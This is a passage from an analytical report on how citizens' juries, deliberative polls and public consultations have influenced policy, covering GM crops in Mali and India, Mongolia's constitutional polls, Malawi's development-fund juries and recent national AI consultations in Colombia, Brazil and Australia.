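Opponents of GM crops also distrusted the jury. Two days before it opened, activists and farmers' leaders meeting in Bamako, the capital, accused the organisers of working for Syngenta and urged witnesses to boycott the hearings. Some of the leaders feared that ordinary farmers would approve GM cotton because they did not understand it. These leaders evidently did not think the verdict was fixed in advance, which is some reassurance given that the organisers openly supported small farmers' movements.

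Seven local radio stations broadcast the hearings live. Pimbert and Barry cite an estimate of at least 1.7 million listeners in Sikasso and across nearby borders, but the estimate came from a broadcaster who sat on the jury's executive committee. Even a much smaller audience would have been very large for a citizens' jury.

On 1 June 2006 the National Assembly spent three hours debating the jury's recommendations and questioning the agriculture minister. That summer, jurors presented their conclusions in Bamako to more than 200 people, including officials and donors.

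### The law that Mali passed

The government had a draft biosafety bill in 2005, before the jury met. It introduced a bill in parliament on 28 February 2007, and the National Assembly passed it on 13 November 2008 by 108 votes to 20 (Noisette 2008, *MALI*, published on a French website critical of GM crops). Members of the national farmers' federation staged a sit-in outside and complained that farmers' organisations had played no part in the process. The president signed the law on 1 December.

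The environment minister told deputies that the law was neither for nor against GM organisms. The law, which the Journal officiel de la République du Mali (2009) printed in full, is strict but allows them in principle. It differs from the jury's requests in several ways.

| What jurors asked for | What the 2008 law provides |
|---|---|
| No GM crops in Mali | GM crops allowed with written permission from the environment ministry |
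| No GM research | Research allowed with permission |
| Checks on imported food for GM ingredients | Permission, risk assessment and labelling for GM products |
| A role for farmers in every stage of research | A right for anyone to comment in writing on an application |
| Protection for local seeds and farming | No permission for products that would harm the economy, society or local knowledge |

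The law also makes importers, distributors and developers jointly liable for damage, and lets the ministry withdraw permission if new evidence of risk appears. These protections are strong, but the jury may not be the reason for them. The Organisation of African Unity had published a model biosafety law in 2001 with similar rules on social effects and liability, and Mali could have borrowed from it.

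The law may even have become weaker on public participation. Pimbert and Barry write that the proposed legislation required a national public consultation before any GM organism entered Mali, even for testing. Under Article 14 of the final law, the ministry "may" hold one. It must take into account any opinions it receives, but it can choose not to hold the consultation at which most farmers would be able to give theirs.

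### Did the jury delay the law?

Pimbert and Barry claim that the jury caused the government to postpone the legislation indefinitely. The best support comes from Peter Bryant, who trained the Gambian assembly's facilitators and interviewed officials in Mali about five months after the verdict. One civil servant, who had been trying to get the legislation to the Council of Ministers, blamed the jury for the delay. The coordinator of an international biosafety project agreed, and complained that the jury had spread misinformation.

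These officials wanted the law, so they had no obvious reason to flatter the jury. But they may have found it convenient to blame misinformed farmers for a delay that had several causes. Bryant visited with the organisers' permission and drew on their earlier work, so his findings are not fully independent of theirs.

The bill reached parliament thirteen months after the verdict, so the jury could not have delayed its introduction by more than that, even if ministers had been ready to introduce it the day after the hearings. One official told Bryant that the government planned to wait until the public forgot the recommendations and then try again, which fits what happened next.

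The bill then spent more than 20 months in parliament, where other people clearly influenced its progress. Assétou Founè Samaké, a Malian geneticist and campaigner against GM crops, told Grain de sel that her coalition had worked closely with the previous deputies and made them more critical of the technology. An election then replaced many of them, and the coalition did not reach the newcomers in time. She also blamed energetic lobbying by supporters of GM crops. Her account attributes the law's eventual passage mainly to organised campaigning and the election.

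Mali was not especially slow by regional standards either. *Togo : Adoption d'une loi sur les OGM* (Noisette, 2008) reports that Togo passed its biosafety law on 30 December 2008, a month after Mali's president signed his. Benin, which had imposed a moratorium on GM crops, still had no such law in 2019, when the Gouvernement du Bénin was asking parliament to adopt one. Burkina Faso moved much faster. According to InfOGM, it began field trials in 2003 and issued rules by decree in 2004 without a parliamentary debate. A determined government could evidently act quickly, but many did not, whether or not their country had held a farmers' jury.

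The Sikasso assembly that convened the jury had no power over national biosafety law. It could adopt the verdict as its own position and pass it on, and its president told Bryant he would follow the jurors' opinion. The assembly's influence came from the region's economic importance. A senior civil servant said, "Because Sikasso is so important the government is scared to go forward." Malian farmers had also gone on strike in 1991, 1996 and 2000. A jury of 45 people from a region with less cotton and fewer organised farmers would probably have worried ministers less.

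The jury therefore probably contributed to a delay of some months, perhaps up to a year, but it did not persuade the government to ban GM crops. Pimbert and Barry overstate the result when they call it a government decision not to introduce GM cotton.

Noisette (2009) found in *La loi votée en 2008 n’est toujours pas applicable faute de décrets* that, as of March 2009, Mali had issued none of the decrees needed to apply the 2008 law, so nobody could legally grow GM crops, even as an experiment. Pimbert and Barry credit farmers' organisations, encouraged by the jury, with blocking these decrees ever since, but at least one was issued. *Décret N°10-683/P-RM du 30 décembre 2010* (Journal officiel de la République du Mali, 2011) set out the membership and duties of the National Biosafety Committee, which the law required.

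Burkina Faso's experience gives a rough idea of what Mali missed. About 80,000 farmers there had planted Bt cotton by 2010, which suggests that many West African growers found it attractive when they could try it. But its fibres were shorter than those of local varieties, which caused heavy losses, and the government phased the crop out by 2016. Some Sikasso jurors had correctly predicted that genetic modification would have unintended effects on the plant, although the fibres were not their main concern.

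### India's hearings on Bt brinjal

India's public hearings on Bt brinjal, a GM aubergine, had a much clearer result. Mahyco, an Indian seed company partly owned by Monsanto, had developed it with a Monsanto gene and support from USAID. In October 2009 the government's expert committee on genetic engineering approved it for commercial growing, which would have made it India's first GM food crop.

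Jairam Ramesh, the environment minister, postponed the final decision and announced public hearings. Between 13 January and 6 February 2010, he heard from farmers, scientists, companies and campaigners in seven cities, including Kolkata and Bhubaneswar in major brinjal-growing states. About 8,000 people attended. Three days after the last hearing, he imposed a moratorium until independent studies satisfied both the public and scientists that the crop was safe.

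These hearings were an open consultation, without the selection by lot used for a mini-public. Companies and campaign groups could bring supporters, so the reaction in a Hyderabad hall was little guide to what most Indians thought. Sikasso had the better process by the usual standards of deliberation, but India's minister had the power to stop the crop himself.

The agriculture minister, Sharad Pawar, disputed Ramesh's authority, maintaining that the expert committee's approval was final. But the committee worked under the environment ministry, so Ramesh was in a strong position to overrule it. Because he had called the hearings himself, he also did not need to persuade another ministry to pay attention to them.

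State governments gave Ramesh another reason to refuse. Agriculture is largely their responsibility under India's constitution, and he had written to their chief ministers for their views. In his decision statement, he reported that every state that replied had expressed concern. Approving the seed would have meant a dispute with the governments whose officials would have to supervise it, so he might have hesitated even if he had faced 8,000 supporters of Bt brinjal.

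Organised campaigns had spent years publicising doubts about the company's safety tests and finding scientists willing to criticise them. Ramesh's statement cited disagreement among scientists, opposition from the states, negative public feeling and the lack of any urgent need for the crop. The hearings are the most likely source of the point about public feeling, but the other three reasons could have justified a moratorium without the hearings.

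It is impossible to say whether the hearings changed Ramesh's mind or gave him public backing for a decision he already favoured. He imposed the moratorium three days after the last hearing, which is consistent with either explanation. The hearings at least made him explain himself in public, and he published his reasons at length along with many of the submissions. The moratorium has not stopped all cultivation, since inspectors found Bt brinjal growing illegally in the northern state of Haryana in 2019.

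### Consensus conferences in Latin America

Latin American organisers have used the Danish consensus conference for imported technologies, with less visible effects. Argentina held one on GM food in 2000, four years after its government approved GM soybeans. By then, farmers were growing them on most of the country's soybean land. A lay panel could still discuss labelling or future crops, but it was too late to advise on whether Argentina should start growing GM crops.

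The Pan American Health Organization supported a conference in Chile in 2003 on how clinics should handle patients' medical records. Chile passed a law in 2012 that treats these records as sensitive data and gives patients a right to see them. The law came nine years after the conference, and countries without such a conference passed similar laws, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the conference had any influence.

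Uruguay's panel on nuclear power, which researchers from the public University of the Republic convened in 2010, was more closely tied to a pending government decision. The government was studying whether to build a nuclear plant, and the lay panel advised against one for the time being. Uruguay did not build the plant, but the panel's advice may not have been the reason. A 1997 law already banned nuclear power, and the country was turning to wind energy, which soon became a major source of its electricity.

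None of the three conferences had a sponsor that could put the advice into effect or legally require the government to respond. A university or a health organisation can run a careful process and publish a good report, but it then has to find a minister willing to read it.

### Uganda's jury on medical records

In July 2022, a fifteen-member citizens' jury in Uganda spent two days considering researchers' access to electronic medical records. Most clinics had not yet adopted such records. Six months before the jury met, an advisory committee had found out what local people knew about these records and what worried them.

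The organisers took unusual care to make the subject easy to understand. A drama group performed ten-minute plays in English and Luganda, a widely spoken local language, that showed how sharing records could help or harm patients. An artist painted the jurors' concerns on a large canvas as they talked, and jurors who disliked writing could give their reactions on camera. Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke explain that the organisers used the arts to reduce the influence of hierarchy in Ugandan schools and society.

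The jurors unanimously agreed that researchers could use the records if the data were anonymised and suitable safeguards were in place. A hospital can use a conditional answer like this more easily than a plain yes or no, because it can write the conditions into its contracts and software from the start. Adding them later, when dozens of clinics already send their data to a central system, would be slower and more expensive.

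Although the jury was held early, Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke report no change in law or hospital practice as a result. The jury was part of a research project on electronic records, so its most direct audience was probably the researchers who wanted to use those records.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The GM cases are a good guide to the politics of importing AI. In both, a foreign developer owns the essential component, donors may pay for the first rules, and local people live with effects that the developer did not study. The Sikasso jurors raised practical questions about seed prices, laboratory equipment and quarrels between neighbours over contaminated fields. Patients and nurses could ask similar questions about a triage chatbot, such as who pays for the phone data or what happens when the clinic loses power.

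The cases also show the value of a commissioner who has the power to act on the results. Like Ramesh, a health minister who orders a jury on a triage chatbot has that power, in this case because the minister can refuse to buy the product. A regional council in the same country would lack it, as Sikasso's did, and could only hope that the verdict embarrassed national officials into acting.

The comparison is much less useful for deciding when and how to regulate. A GM seed has to pass a single legal checkpoint before farmers may plant it. Under Article 8 of Mali's law, nobody may import, test or sell a GM organism without permission. Smugglers can evade such a rule, as happened with illegal brinjal in Haryana, but a company that wants to sell seed openly has to wait for approval. Most countries have no equivalent checkpoint for AI. A nurse can consult a foreign chatbot on her own phone the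 day it comes out, and a hospital may acquire one through a routine update to its office software.

Postponing a law has a different effect on AI than it had on GM cotton. When Mali's government postponed its biosafety law, GM cotton stayed out of the country, so a jury that only caused a delay still gave its members some of what they wanted. If a government postpones its AI law, people keep using AI without the law's protection. Delay was the most plausible effect of the Sikasso jury, but it would probably be the wrong aim for a jury on AI.

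AI products also change after approval. Bt cotton carries the same inserted gene from one season to the next, but a developer can alter a chatbot overnight. A jury that approved a triage chatbot in January would not have judged the updated version that patients used in June. Mali's law partly addresses this problem by requiring companies to report new information about risks and letting the ministry withdraw permission. A health ministry could put similar terms in its contract and require new tests after every major update.

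In one respect, AI is easier to reverse than a GM crop. A clinic can stop using a chatbot the same day, but pollen that has spread to neighbouring fields can't be recovered. That makes a cautious trial more reasonable for AI than the Sikasso jurors thought it was for GM cotton. A jury could approve the chatbot in ten clinics for six months, set a limit on missed emergencies and meet again to examine the results. The ministry would have to keep enough nurses on duty to take over if the jury then told it to stop.

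## Effects on policy when governments agreed to hear the results

Nobody in Mali's national government had promised to answer the Sikasso jury. Other organisers have asked a council or mayor for that promise before recruiting anyone. Mongolia's parliament went further and made deliberative polls a legal step in amending parts of the constitution. Such commitments make influence easier to study because researchers know whose decisions to check.

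### A scale of uptake

Uptake is what a decision-maker does with the recommendations. If a jury recommends that a health ministry require a nurse to confirm all advice from a triage chatbot, the ministry's response could fall at any of five levels.

| Level | What the ministry does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | Files the report | Silence after the promised date |
| A reply | Meets the jurors or answers in writing | Minutes or a letter |
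| A cited influence | Names the jury as a reason for its rule | A speech or an official statement |
| A changed decision | Adopts a rule it would not otherwise have adopted | Earlier plans that pointed the other way |
| A standing procedure | Has to consult citizens again before changing the rule | A law, and a record of officials obeying it |

A case can skip levels. A minister may change her mind without crediting anyone, or may say a jury persuaded her when she had already made the decision. A standing procedure guarantees only that officials will consult the public again, and they could ignore the results every time.

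A changed decision is the hardest level to establish, because nobody can observe what the government would have done without the jury. If a jury never makes a ministry less likely to adopt its advice, the probability that a matching policy is due to the jury is:

(chance of adoption with the jury − chance without it) / chance with the jury

Suppose the ministry was 80% likely to require a nurse without the jury, and the jury raised that to 90%. If the ministry then adopts the rule, the probability that the jury made the difference is (90 − 80) / 90, or about 11%. If the jury instead raised the chance from 10% to 50%, that probability is 80%. Both cases would add one to a count of "recommendations implemented".

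Nobody knows these chances for a real ministry, but some evidence can help estimate them. Earlier drafts show what officials had planned. It also helps to know whether other groups were demanding the same thing, and whether the government had to give up something it wanted.

### Inspecting a development fund in Malawi

Malawi's Constituency Development Fund pays for small local projects, and members of parliament (MPs) have long had a large say in how the money is spent. In 2020 the council and MPs of Salima District let five citizens' juries examine how the fund worked there. Each jury had 20 residents of one constituency. Edwin Msewa, a Malawian consultant, organised the juries with advice from the Australian foundation newDemocracy and money from the United Nations Democracy Fund.

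The juries ran from July to December. Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke describe about ten weeks of field investigation and deliberation, during which jurors visited project sites, interviewed the people involved and read the paperwork. The jurors' own account, newDemocracy's *Report of Citizen Assembly Meetings & Recommendation*, reads like an audit. At most of the sites they visited, jurors struggled to find out who had chosen the project. MPs usually let committees from their election campaigns run the work. The council kept 5% of the fund to pay for monitoring but did not monitor, and council officials confided that some projects existed only on paper.

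The jurors asked the council to choose projects from village plans, obey the procurement law and publish audits for each constituency. They also wanted communities to elect the committee that ran each project. Much of this was already compulsory, and the jurors concluded that the main problem was people ignoring the fund's guidelines. The recommendations were easy to accept because an MP can hardly object in public to following the rules. Their influence is also hard to trace, because a council that starts obeying the guidelines may be doing so out of worry about its auditors.

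In *Exploring Worldwide Democratic Innovations*, Msewa (2022) reports that the MPs and the council called the recommendations reasonable and committed to them. He also reports a "noticeable improvement" in consultation and transparency, and mentions interviews with several jurors. His source for both the commitment and the better-run projects is a newspaper article headlined "Salima MPs and district officials accused of abusing CDF" (the fund's initials).

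Later accounts of the juries' influence differ. In February 2026 MacDonald-Nelson and Terry, who work for DemocracyNext, wrote that the juries had a "lasting impact" and that people still use them as evidence for changing the law on the fund. A month later, in a paper for the same institute, Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke called the juries' influence on policy "largely symbolic and relational" and found little evidence of concrete reform. The second judgement is more convincing, partly because it draws on an interview with Msewa, who had good reason to claim more influence.

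The national rules did change, but through the courts. In May 2025 three judges ruled it unconstitutional for MPs to select, implement and monitor the fund's projects, as Nzangaya (2025) reports in *Malawi court finds legislators' local voting and development fund powers violate constitution*. Parliament voted that December to write MPs' control into the constitution, but the president vetoed the bill in January, according to International IDEA's *Parliament passes law entrenching MPs control over corruption-marred development fund* (2025).

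The ruling is hard to count as a late success for the juries, because the jurors had wanted MPs to have full responsibility for seeing that projects went to plan, which is close to what the judges ruled out. Plenty of other people also wanted reform. Afrobarometer's *Malawians say Constituency Development Fund benefits politicians most* (2025) found that 72% of those who had heard of the fund thought it mostly benefited politicians. On the evidence so far, Salima's juries got a sympathetic reply and perhaps some better-run projects.

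The result of a simpler exercise in Malawi is easier to trace. Between 2011 and 2018, groups of citizens and officials scored the performance of 24 district and city councils. Msewa writes that in Ntchisi District the scoring exposed the theft of medicines from the hospital, and that the council ordered the gatekeepers to search every bag. The council could give that order itself, at almost no cost, and anyone walking through the gate could see whether the gatekeepers obeyed it.

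### Flood warnings and village clinics in Uganda

In 2014 researchers from Makerere University held deliberative polls in Bududa and Butaleja, two Ugandan farming districts that suffer from floods and rock slides. USAID supported the work, and Stanford's deliberative polling centre advised on it. An advisory group that included local and national officials drew up 36 policy options on resettlement, land and population pressure. Each poll lasted two days, and 201 people completed it in Bududa and 217 in Butaleja.

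Some changes in opinion would be useful to an engineer. The share of Butaleja participants who considered text-message flood warnings important fell from 60% to 42%, while the share who considered sirens important rose from 79% to 92%. *Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa* (Fishkin, Mayega and colleagues, 2017) attributes this to unreliable phone signals and electricity. Support for keeping settlers off high-risk land rose from 46% to 67%.

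The findings on clinics and schools were more awkward for the government. District officials had been closing small clinics, or not rebuilding them after disasters, to concentrate care in fewer, better ones, and had been merging schools for the same reason. Participants in Bududa ranked village clinics second among the 36 options and one-room schools in remote areas third.

Fishkin and colleagues report that officials were "receptive", which counts as a reply on the scale above. They do not name any clinic that a district reopened, and they leave the effects on policy to a separate analysis. The published account therefore cannot support a claim that the polls changed a decision.

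The format also gave officials a fair reason to hesitate, because participants rated the importance of each option separately and could approve of nearby clinics without giving anything up. In Bududa, 99% rated encouraging girls to go to school as important, which was predictable without a poll. A district that can afford one good clinic or three basic ones would need to know which people prefer.

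### Ranking public works in Zeguo and Ulaanbaatar

In 2005, Zeguo, a township in eastern China, had about 40 million yuan for public works and a list of 30 projects that would have cost more than three times as much. It held a deliberative poll to help choose among them. James Fishkin, Baogang He and colleagues described the poll in the *British Journal of Political Science* in 2010. About 235 randomly chosen residents rated the projects, discussed them, and rated them again. Sewage treatment ended up near the top. The local people's congress, the township's legislature, then approved the leading projects.

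This is better evidence of a changed decision than anything from Salima or Bududa, because the congress acted on a list from the poll. The size of the change is less certain, since officials had proposed all 30 projects and could presumably live with any of them, and sewage projects might have done well without the poll. The township held further polls and in 2008 let residents discuss its whole budget. This began to look like a standing procedure, but it depended on local party leaders wanting to continue.

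The mayor of Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia's capital, made a similar commitment after residents deliberated on 14 projects. Fishkin told Stanford News (2017) that the mayor ordered the city's borrowing to follow the public's ranking. Such an order leaves officials little room to claim later that citizens wanted something else.

### Mongolia's constitution

The Ulaanbaatar poll helped Gombojav Zandanshatar, an MP with ties to Stanford, persuade parliament to pass a law requiring deliberative polling on 9 February 2017. Parliament also required itself to hold a deliberative poll before amending certain constitutional provisions on parliament, the president and the prime minister. The law also covers some local projects and the planning of some public spaces, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Mongolia Holds Its Second Ever National Deliberative Poll*.

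The first national poll followed within three months. The national statistics office selected 1,568 households and interviewed one adult in 1,515 of them. It invited 785 of these people to the capital, and 669 came for the weekend of 29 and 30 April. The table shows their answers beside the amendments that parliament passed in November 2019. The answers come from *Deliberative Polling for Constitutional Change in Mongolia* (Fishkin and Zandanshatar, 2017), and the amendments are described in *Mongolia’s Long, Participatory Route to Constitutional Reforms* (Odonkhuu, 2020).

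| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Result in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second chamber of parliament | 61% | 30% | Not adopted |
| Have parliament and local councils elect the president | 36% | 33% | Not adopted |
| Limit presidents to a single six-year term | 61.5% | 41% | Adopted |
| Let the prime minister appoint and dismiss the cabinet | 57% | 73% | Adopted |

Three of the four results match what participants wanted. The result on electing the president is the most persuasive. The ruling Mongolian People's Party was the main supporter of ending direct presidential elections, and it held 65 of the 76 seats, enough to amend the constitution alone. But less than a month after the poll, a parliamentary working group submitted a draft that left out this change, along with the second chamber that the opposition Democratic Party had favoured. The ruling party gave up something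 it wanted soon after participants had rejected it, which is consistent with the poll having changed its decision.

The link to the final text is weaker because so much happened in the next two and a half years. Parliament received comments from 327,375 citizens, and another 40,930 people took part in discussions in MPs' constituencies. The president proposed his own draft and threatened to back a presidential system. In the last round of bargaining, the prime minister's power over the cabinet entered the text as one of three Democratic Party demands. This change matches the poll, but the party might well have won it without the poll. The single six-year term became law even though support for it had fallen by a third during the deliberation.

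Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Polling "Fosters Peace and Instigates Positive Change Among People of Mongolia"* quotes a letter to Fishkin from Zandanshatar, who had become speaker of parliament by 2019. In it, he called the poll "a critical part" of the process that shaped the amendments. This counts as a cited influence, though the claim comes from the law's sponsor.

### Whether the Mongolian poll was fair

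In *Mongolia's (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform* (2017), the Mongolian law professor Munkhsaikhan Odonkhuu objects to how parliament ran the poll. He points out that the ruling party's majority chose the six themes and appointed all eight members of the council in charge. The briefing booklet gave five pages to a proposed State Control Organization, described as "the best model", and one or two pages to each of the other 13 issues. He also quotes questions he considers leading. One asked whether the current system for holding high officials accountable worked well, and then what people thought of setting up a new body to do it.

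Fishkin and Zandanshatar reply that two of the questions he quotes do not exist and that the third is balanced when read in full. They add that the booklet had 59 pages, with arguments for and against each of 18 proposals side by side. The questionnaire is online, so readers can check the wording. But a booklet of that length can still favour one proposal, and they do not dispute his point about the five pages.

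People with their own aims also interpreted the poll's results. The council warned that participants had heard about ways to improve accountability, not about creating a new constitutional body. Odonkhuu writes that the working group nevertheless used their answers to justify the State Control Organization. Later rounds of consultation removed the proposal to add two new branches of government, which included this organization. These wider but less representative consultations seem to have corrected a mistake that the random sample had made easier.

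### What became of the polling law

Parliament has since shown that its own standing procedure does little to bind it. The 2019 amendments had allowed only the prime minister and four other ministers to keep seats in parliament. The Constitutional Court struck down that limit on 15 August 2022. Nine days later parliament changed the procedure for amending the constitution so that it could confirm the ruling, and the next day it deleted the limit. Odonkhuu (2023), in *Will Recent Constitutional Amendments Promote Political Pluralism in Mongolia?*, mentions no deliberative poll before the change. Soon afterwards the cabinet had 20 ministers, 14 of them also MPs.

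Parliament did hold a poll before the next amendment. In February 2023 organisers brought a random sample of 795 people to the capital to discuss 22 questions. The council had drafted 57 questions, and a parliamentary committee asked it to cut the number, reword some and add one on rewriting the whole constitution.

Most participants opposed frequent amendments to the constitution and a complete rewrite. They wanted parliament to pass the 15 laws still needed to put the 2019 amendments into effect. The authorities emphasised other answers, interpreting participants' support for improving parliament's capacity to represent citizens as support for more MPs. Odonkhuu notes that it could equally have meant support for more women in parliament or less money in politics. On 31 May parliament amended the constitution again, raising the number of seats from 76 to 126 and introducing a mixed electoral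 system.

Participants had backed a mixed system, so officials had some basis for claiming a mandate. But officials would have had far less freedom to interpret the answer if the question had been "Should parliament have 126 members?" If a jury supported "safer use of AI in clinics", a health ministry could likewise interpret that as support for buying a better chatbot or for buying none.

### Showing the public's answers to Tanzania's elite

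Public input can influence policy only if people with power care what the public thinks. After the experiment on gas revenue with Tanzanian citizens, the same team tested whether members of the country's elite cared. In September 2015 they began surveying people from the mailing lists of ministries, universities, charities and development banks. 124 people answered, 44 at an event in Dar es Salaam and 80 online. A random half saw the citizens' results before giving their own opinions on nine questions. *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?* (Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues, 2018) lists 67 people in the control group and 56 in the group that saw the results, a total one short of the 124 who answered.

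The team converted all answers to a scale one unit long. People who saw the results moved 0.19 toward spending the gas money now, with a margin of error of 0.12 at the 95% confidence level. They also moved 0.15 further against using the gas as collateral for loans, with a margin of 0.10. Two other shifts, of 0.13 and 0.12, had margins of error slightly larger than the shifts. The remaining five shifts were smaller, and chance could easily explain them.

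Only the first shift clearly brought the elite closer to the public. On spending, the elite control group was almost exactly neutral, while citizens leaned strongly toward spending now. On loans, citizens were neutral and the elite already opposed borrowing, so elites who saw the public's answers moved further from the public's position. The test's nine noisy estimates are not enough to support Birdsall and colleagues' summary that elites moved marginally closer to citizens on nearly all issues.

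An earlier Center for Global Development blog post, *Can Poll Results Sway Elite Opinion on Tanzania's Resource Boom?*, described six shifts as significant at the 10% level, but three of them are not significant at that level in the 2018 report. The post states the limits of the test more plainly than the report does, calling the test "somewhat contrived" and describing the sample as people who attend gas policy events at five-star hotels.

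Even a large shift in such a survey would be much weaker evidence than a policy decision. Only about 3% of the control group worked in government. Respondents answered soon after seeing the figures and could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. Agreeing also had no consequences for them, whereas a finance minister who decides to spend the gas revenue has to defend the choice to lenders and to colleagues who want it for something else, perhaps a year after reading the poll.

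### Brazil's policy conferences

Brazil offers more evidence of recommendations turning into national law, but from a different kind of participation. Its government convenes national conferences on subjects such as health, women's rights and food. Local meetings elect delegates to state conferences, which elect delegates to the national one. Thamy Pogrebinschi and David Samuels argued in *Comparative Politics* in 2014 that these conferences have influenced national policy, contrary to the common view that participation works only on a small scale.

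For example, a national conference on social assistance in December 2003 called for a single system to replace a patchwork of local services. The government introduced one in 2005, and Congress wrote it into law in 2011.

Many delegates belong to unions, professional associations and social movements, and others represent the government. None are chosen by lottery. Their affiliations probably help their recommendations succeed, because these organisations can lobby Congress for years afterwards, while a jury usually disbands after its report. They also make the conferences' influence harder to isolate, because the Workers' Party took office in 2003 with close ties to many of these movements. A conference and a ministry could both want a reform without either having persuaded the other.

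The conferences are therefore better at getting proposals adopted than at including a broad range of people. A cleaner with no union and no spare evenings is unlikely to become a national delegate on health. She could be invited to a citizens' jury, but its report would have fewer supporters in Congress.

### Who wrote the evidence

Most of these accounts come from people who helped run the process. Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, is an author of the main accounts of the Ugandan and Chinese polls and of the Tanzanian test. He defended the Mongolian poll together with the politician who had sponsored the law. Msewa organised Salima's juries and then evaluated them. The same is true of accounts of success outside mini-publics. MacDonald-Nelson and Terry credit people's assemblies in Lagos with a new health centre and repaired roads. They do so in a passage about the work of Yiaga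 Africa, which runs the assemblies and had a staff member at the meeting they were reporting on.

Organisers know things that outsiders do not, and some report disappointing results, as the Tanzanian team did when it found that an information film changed no opinions. But the most useful details about Mongolia's polls come from Odonkhuu, who had no stake in the method. There is no comparable outside critic for Salima or the Ugandan districts.

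Failures are also less likely to be published. Suppose 20 out of 100 processes change a decision. If organisers write up 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, readers will find 16 of each and conclude that public input works half the time, when the true rate is 20%.

The OECD had follow-up data for so few of its 289 processes that the share in which authorities carried out more than half the recommendations could be anywhere from 15% to 96%.

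### Governments that ask only safe questions

Even if officials in Zeguo followed the poll, residents may not have gained much power. Baogang He and the political theorist Mark Warren use the term "authoritarian deliberation" for cases where a ruling party consults citizens seriously on some questions but does not let them choose who governs. The party secretary could let residents choose between sewers and roads because neither threatened him, but he did not consult them on whether he should keep his job.

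This objection is strong against anyone who treats Zeguo as a step toward democracy, but weaker against the narrower claim that residents influenced how the town spent its money. People who wanted sewage treatment benefited from getting it, whatever the party's motives. A government may also consult residents to find out what they want before it builds something unpopular.

Elected governments choose safe questions too. Salima's MPs agreed to hear from juries that mostly asked them to obey existing rules. Mongolia's ruling party chose the themes for the 2017 poll, though one of its own proposals still failed. The best test is how a government responds when citizens give an answer it dislikes. Mongolia's parliament seems to have passed this test in 2017, when it dropped the proposal for indirect presidential elections. It did worse in 2023, when participants wanted fewer amendments but parliament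 passed another within four months.

Cape Town may soon provide a similar test. MacDonald-Nelson and Terry report that the mayor's office has signed an agreement to receive and consider the recommendations of a planned climate assembly on transport. The mayor can still reject any that are expensive. The city's response to a request for bus lanes on roads where wealthy residents drive to work would be better evidence of the assembly's influence than its response to a request for cleaner bus stops.

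## Public input on national AI rules so far

Colombia, Brazil and Chile have sought public input on AI, but none of them chose participants by lot. In Cape Town, the mayor may soon have to respond to a citizens' assembly on transport.

Colombia relied mainly on an open consultation. Brazil's Senate appointed an expert commission, a small group of specialists who write the text after hearing evidence. Chile added round tables, where people from universities, companies, public bodies and campaign groups discuss a subject. A round table is closer to a mini-public than a comment form is, because participants have to listen to each other. But it mostly attracts people who already work on AI or care about it.

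### Colombia's nine-day consultation

In August 2023 Colombia's science ministry announced that it would write a roadmap for the ethical and sustainable adoption of AI. It accepted comments on the draft through an online form from 29 January to 6 February 2024. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno 2025) compares this consultation with similar ones in Australia and the United States.

Only 73 people answered, about one in 700,000 Colombians. Of these, 42 came from academia, 18 from the private sector, eight from public bodies and three from civil society organisations. Only one answered as a private individual.

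The ministry did little to reach anyone else. It put the form on its website but seems to have advertised it on social media only on 1 February, five days before the deadline. It did not attach the draft to the announcement, and one respondent had trouble finding the draft. Aaronson and Moreno found no community events, press coverage or partnerships with civil society groups to publicise the consultation. The ministry had already consulted academics and industry leaders while preparing the roadmap, so in the open stage it mostly heard from the same kinds of people again.

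Most respondents were specialists, they never met, and they had at most nine days to read a national roadmap and comment on it. These problems were more serious than the small number of respondents. Aaronson and Moreno criticise all three governments for hearing from less than 1% of their populations, but 1% of Colombians would mean about half a million responses, and 73 people would be more than enough for a citizens' jury.

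The ministry published the final roadmap six days after the form closed and wrote in it that citizens' opinions and technical suggestions had improved the text. When Aaronson and Moreno asked for details in 2025, officials replied by email that a technical team had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones. But the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not identify any changes based on the comments.

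Six days is long enough to read 73 forms, so the speed alone proves little. The missing list of changes matters more, because without it someone who had asked for stronger privacy rules, for example, could not find out whether officials had accepted, rejected or overlooked the idea.

Colombia had given fuller replies in an earlier consultation, on an ethical framework for AI. Hernández, Canales and de Souza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Participation in Latin America*, count 31 participants who made 309 comments on the first version. The private sector made 49% of the comments and civil society organisations 9%. The president's office published a spreadsheet with a reply to every comment and emailed it to participants. Many replies gave no reasons and said only that a task force or an expert council might consider the point. One industry participant told Hernández and colleagues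 that the government had partly taken its input into account, while two civil society groups thought it had not. Three responses are too few to show a bias toward companies.

Australia, which also relies mainly on foreign models, made a greater effort. It accepted comments for two months in 2023, received 510 submissions and held 12 events with 549 participants. People may also have been more willing to respond because of Robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully used automated calculations to reclaim welfare payments. An official inquiry into the scheme published its report during the consultation.

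The Australian government then published a response that linked concerns to planned measures. For instance, many submissions had asked for specialist oversight, and the government set up a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems fair for Colombia and the United States, which received 326 comments on open AI models and did not show how they affected its report. It seems harsh on Australia, although an expert group is a modest concession.

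### Brazil's commission of jurists

A commission of 18 jurists, led by the judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, wrote the draft that became Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023. The Senate appointed the commission in 2022 to combine several existing bills into one. The commission heard invited specialists in public hearings and accepted written submissions.

This gave companies, researchers and rights groups a chance to put their case to the people writing the law, but gave much less of a chance to anyone without an organisation behind them. Digital-rights groups criticised the commission's lack of racial diversity, in a country where more than half the population is Black or of mixed race. Diversity matters a great deal for issues like facial recognition, because some systems make more mistakes with darker-skinned faces, and a mistake can lead to a wrongful arrest.

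Campaigners wanted a complete ban on police use of facial recognition in public places. The Senate met this demand only in part. The version it passed in December 2024 restricts live identification but lets the police use it for several purposes, including catching fugitives.

Brazil had used a simpler method, an online consultation, for its 2021 national AI strategy, which was separate from the bill. Of the four countries Hernández and colleagues studied, only Brazil had a platform with a feature for people with visual disabilities. Participants in Brazil and Colombia still reported problems with websites and document formats, and people without internet access could not easily take part.

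### Who took part in Chile

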